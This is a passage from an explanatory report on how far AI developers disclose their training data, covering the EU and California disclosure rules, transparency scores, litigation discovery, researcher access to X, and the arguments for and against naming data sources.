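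The list of crawled domains is more promising. A developer that crawled a million domains would have to name 100,000 of them, and a reader could compare its list with a rival's. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about this rule's scope. Even a correct list would leave out the other 900,000 domains, including many of the small specialist sites whose facts appear nowhere else. The corpus could also include articles from a newspaper missing from the list if they came through a public dataset such as Common Crawl.

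### What developers have published

Developers were slow to publish summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four, none from a leading developer. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled a summary. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any.

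The threat of fines seems to have helped. By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that two of the same researchers help run in Dublin, listed 80 summaries. The lab had graded 64 of them, for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and for usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). Some of the results were:

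| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The lab also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The lab calls this list preliminary because a developer may not need a separate summary for a model that differs little from one it has already described.

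A summary can get a high grade without letting readers identify the sources. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, which, as Blankvoort and colleagues point out, requires relatively little disclosure. Its summary therefore scored well for providing the little information that the form required.

The low grades reflect more basic gaps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version. Common Crawl publishes dated collections, so a reader who knew the version could at least check whether a page had been available to the developer. Google had also published single summaries for families of models, which hides any differences within a family. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries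 for individual models, and these often showed important differences.

For most leading models, a reader who compares two developers' training-data summaries will learn that both crawled the web, bought some data and generated more.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The first major amendment to the AI Act took effect at about the same time, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), but it did not delay enforcement. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

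Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover.

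The Commission may take years over a case. Under a draft procedure, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*).

Enforcement could well produce the missing lists of domains, but it is less likely to catch inaccurate ones, because the Commission does not plan to audit the content of training corpora, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Officials could ask a developer privately about its licensed archives, but the answer would normally stay confidential, and the public form would still not name the archives.

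In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects more broadly that both the EU and the Californian rules leave the practices and reasoning behind a dataset hidden, even when its composition is public. For example, two developers might list the same medical publisher, but their models would learn different things if one developer used every article and the other's filters discarded most of them.

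### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Content:** the number and types of data points, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information, aggregate information about consumers, or synthetic data.
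- **Use:** how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned them, when it collected them, and when it first used them.

As written, this goes further than the EU's form, because "sources or owners" could include the publisher behind every licensed archive. If developers had to name each publisher, a reader could compare OpenAI's list with Google's and see which archives only one of them had.

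Developers have read the law much more loosely. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first filed broad descriptions that stayed close to the phrase "high-level summary" and left out details of particular datasets. Such language can reveal little. One category in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 is "information that we partner with third parties to access", which could cover the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Reddit and any number of sellers that have never been publicly named.

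xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). As IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes, the company relies on three amendments to the US Constitution. The First protects against some kinds of compelled speech, the Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Fourteenth guarantees due process.

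On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that this decision concerned emergency relief and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group that follows the case, said in July that it expected the appeals court's opinion later in the year. Developers still have to comply in the meantime. But a win for California would not by itself produce detailed lists, because the case is about whether the state may demand these summaries at all. Someone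 would still have to establish how specific "sources or owners" must be.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compared developers' openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

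Part of the latest fall comes from a harder test. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made several others stricter. The list of companies changed too. But the number of companies willing to submit their own reports dropped from 14 to 7, which suggests that companies are less willing to disclose.

Training data remains one of the subjects companies are most secretive about. Twelve items cover how a company acquired its data, and five cover the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages.

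| Company | Points for data acquisition | Points for data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral AI and xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

One item in the index asks for a company's five largest sources of licensed data, which is very close to what a study of exclusive data needs. Only IBM disclosed them, so a reader cannot find out from the index whether OpenAI or Google also has data from IBM's sources.

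No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so readers can't tell which developers' scores benefit from that overlap.

IBM's perfect score for data shows that a company can answer these questions and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so with as little harm to its business. IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose lawyers may prefer a supplier that can account for its data, and Wan and colleagues found that developers with business customers are generally more open. But the AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for several of IBM's recent Granite models.

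### The New York Times and OpenAI

A lawsuit can force a developer to show far more than either disclosure law requires. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other newspapers followed. During discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and technical experts search its training data. They worked on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI controlled.

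This arrangement left the newspapers dependent on the company they were suing. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that, after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, and the lawyers said they could no longer use it to show where the articles had been used. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing it deliberately. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had asked for.

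A protective order keeps most of the findings from the public. It lets a company mark evidence as confidential, so that generally only lawyers, approved experts and the court can see it. They may use it only for the case, and lawyers black out the confidential parts of the documents they file. The order protects OpenAI from competitors, but it also prevents the Times's reporters from writing about what the paper's experts found.

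Even if the court unsealed the results, outsiders would learn only part of what they need to compare models. The newspapers have a reason to count their own articles in OpenAI's corpus, but not Reddit's posts or a medical publisher's journals. They also cannot search Google's corpus in a case against OpenAI. Comparing two developers' models would require a separate lawsuit against each developer, with similar searches in both.

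The public learns more when a judge rules or a case settles. A June 2025 ruling in a case that authors brought against Anthropic disclosed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement came with a searchable public list of nearly 500,000 works. This is probably the most specific list of sources that any leading developer has had to reveal. But it covers books that Anthropic downloaded, which may differ from those it used to train any particular model, and there is no comparable list for any rival.

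### Researchers' access to X

Outsiders can also study exclusive data by examining the archive instead of the model, though an owner can prevent this, as X shows. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to give qualified researchers access to public posts so they can study risks to society.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking this rule and two others, on its blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. The Commission found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public posts themselves, and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X has challenged the decision in court.

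xAI owns both X and Grok, so the company that limits access to the posts also benefits from having a model trained on them. Researchers could measure that benefit with the test described earlier, which uses facts posted only on X, but finding such facts requires searching a very large number of posts. If X refuses, only xAI can easily run the test.

Even if the Commission wins, researchers might not get access to posts for this study. The law covers research into risks such as illegal content and threats to elections, so they would have to link differences in what models know to such a risk. Access to posts also would not show which ones xAI had used for training. Still, a searchable archive would let researchers detect a lasting advantage in Grok's answers without seeing its training corpus.

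### Are developers right to keep their sources secret?

xAI argues that training datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public. There is something to this. If a developer names a little-known supplier of engineering manuals, its rivals will know whom to call. But the argument works best for archives that anyone can buy. If the licence is exclusive, rivals learn the supplier's name and still can't have the manuals until the contract ends. It does not work at all for deals that the developer has already announced.

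The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* replies that the companies building these systems should not also decide what the public can know about them. That is a good reason for some disclosure, but it doesn't settle how much. A list of suppliers reveals far less about a developer's methods than the proportions in which it mixed their data or the filters it applied, and outsiders don't need either of those to compare sources.

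A corpus may contain people's addresses, medical histories or private messages, so privacy is a strong reason not to publish it, but a poor reason to withhold the names of publishers. Courts can often protect privacy without refusing access. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI, over its objection, to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

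Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the secrecy than either of these. Wan and colleagues say that copyright litigation discourages developers from disclosing their training data, and a developer that lists every site it crawled gives each owner the first piece of evidence for a claim. Supporters of the EU's rule would answer that the rule is meant to help owners enforce their rights.

Developers have permission to use licensed archives, though, so naming these archives carries little direct risk. It might encourage unpaid publishers to ask why their competitors got a contract, but that would harm the developer much less than losing a copyright case. The EU's form therefore allows the most secrecy about the sources that carry the least legal risk to disclose.

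A fairly short disclosure would let readers compare two models' exclusive sources directly, which present disclosures do not. Each developer would name the archives it had licensed for a model, say whether they were for training or retrieval, and state whether the owner could sell the same rights to others. Companies that own a platform would list its content in the same way. The disclosure could leave out prices, quantities and filtering methods. Readers would still have to test the models to find out what each had learned.
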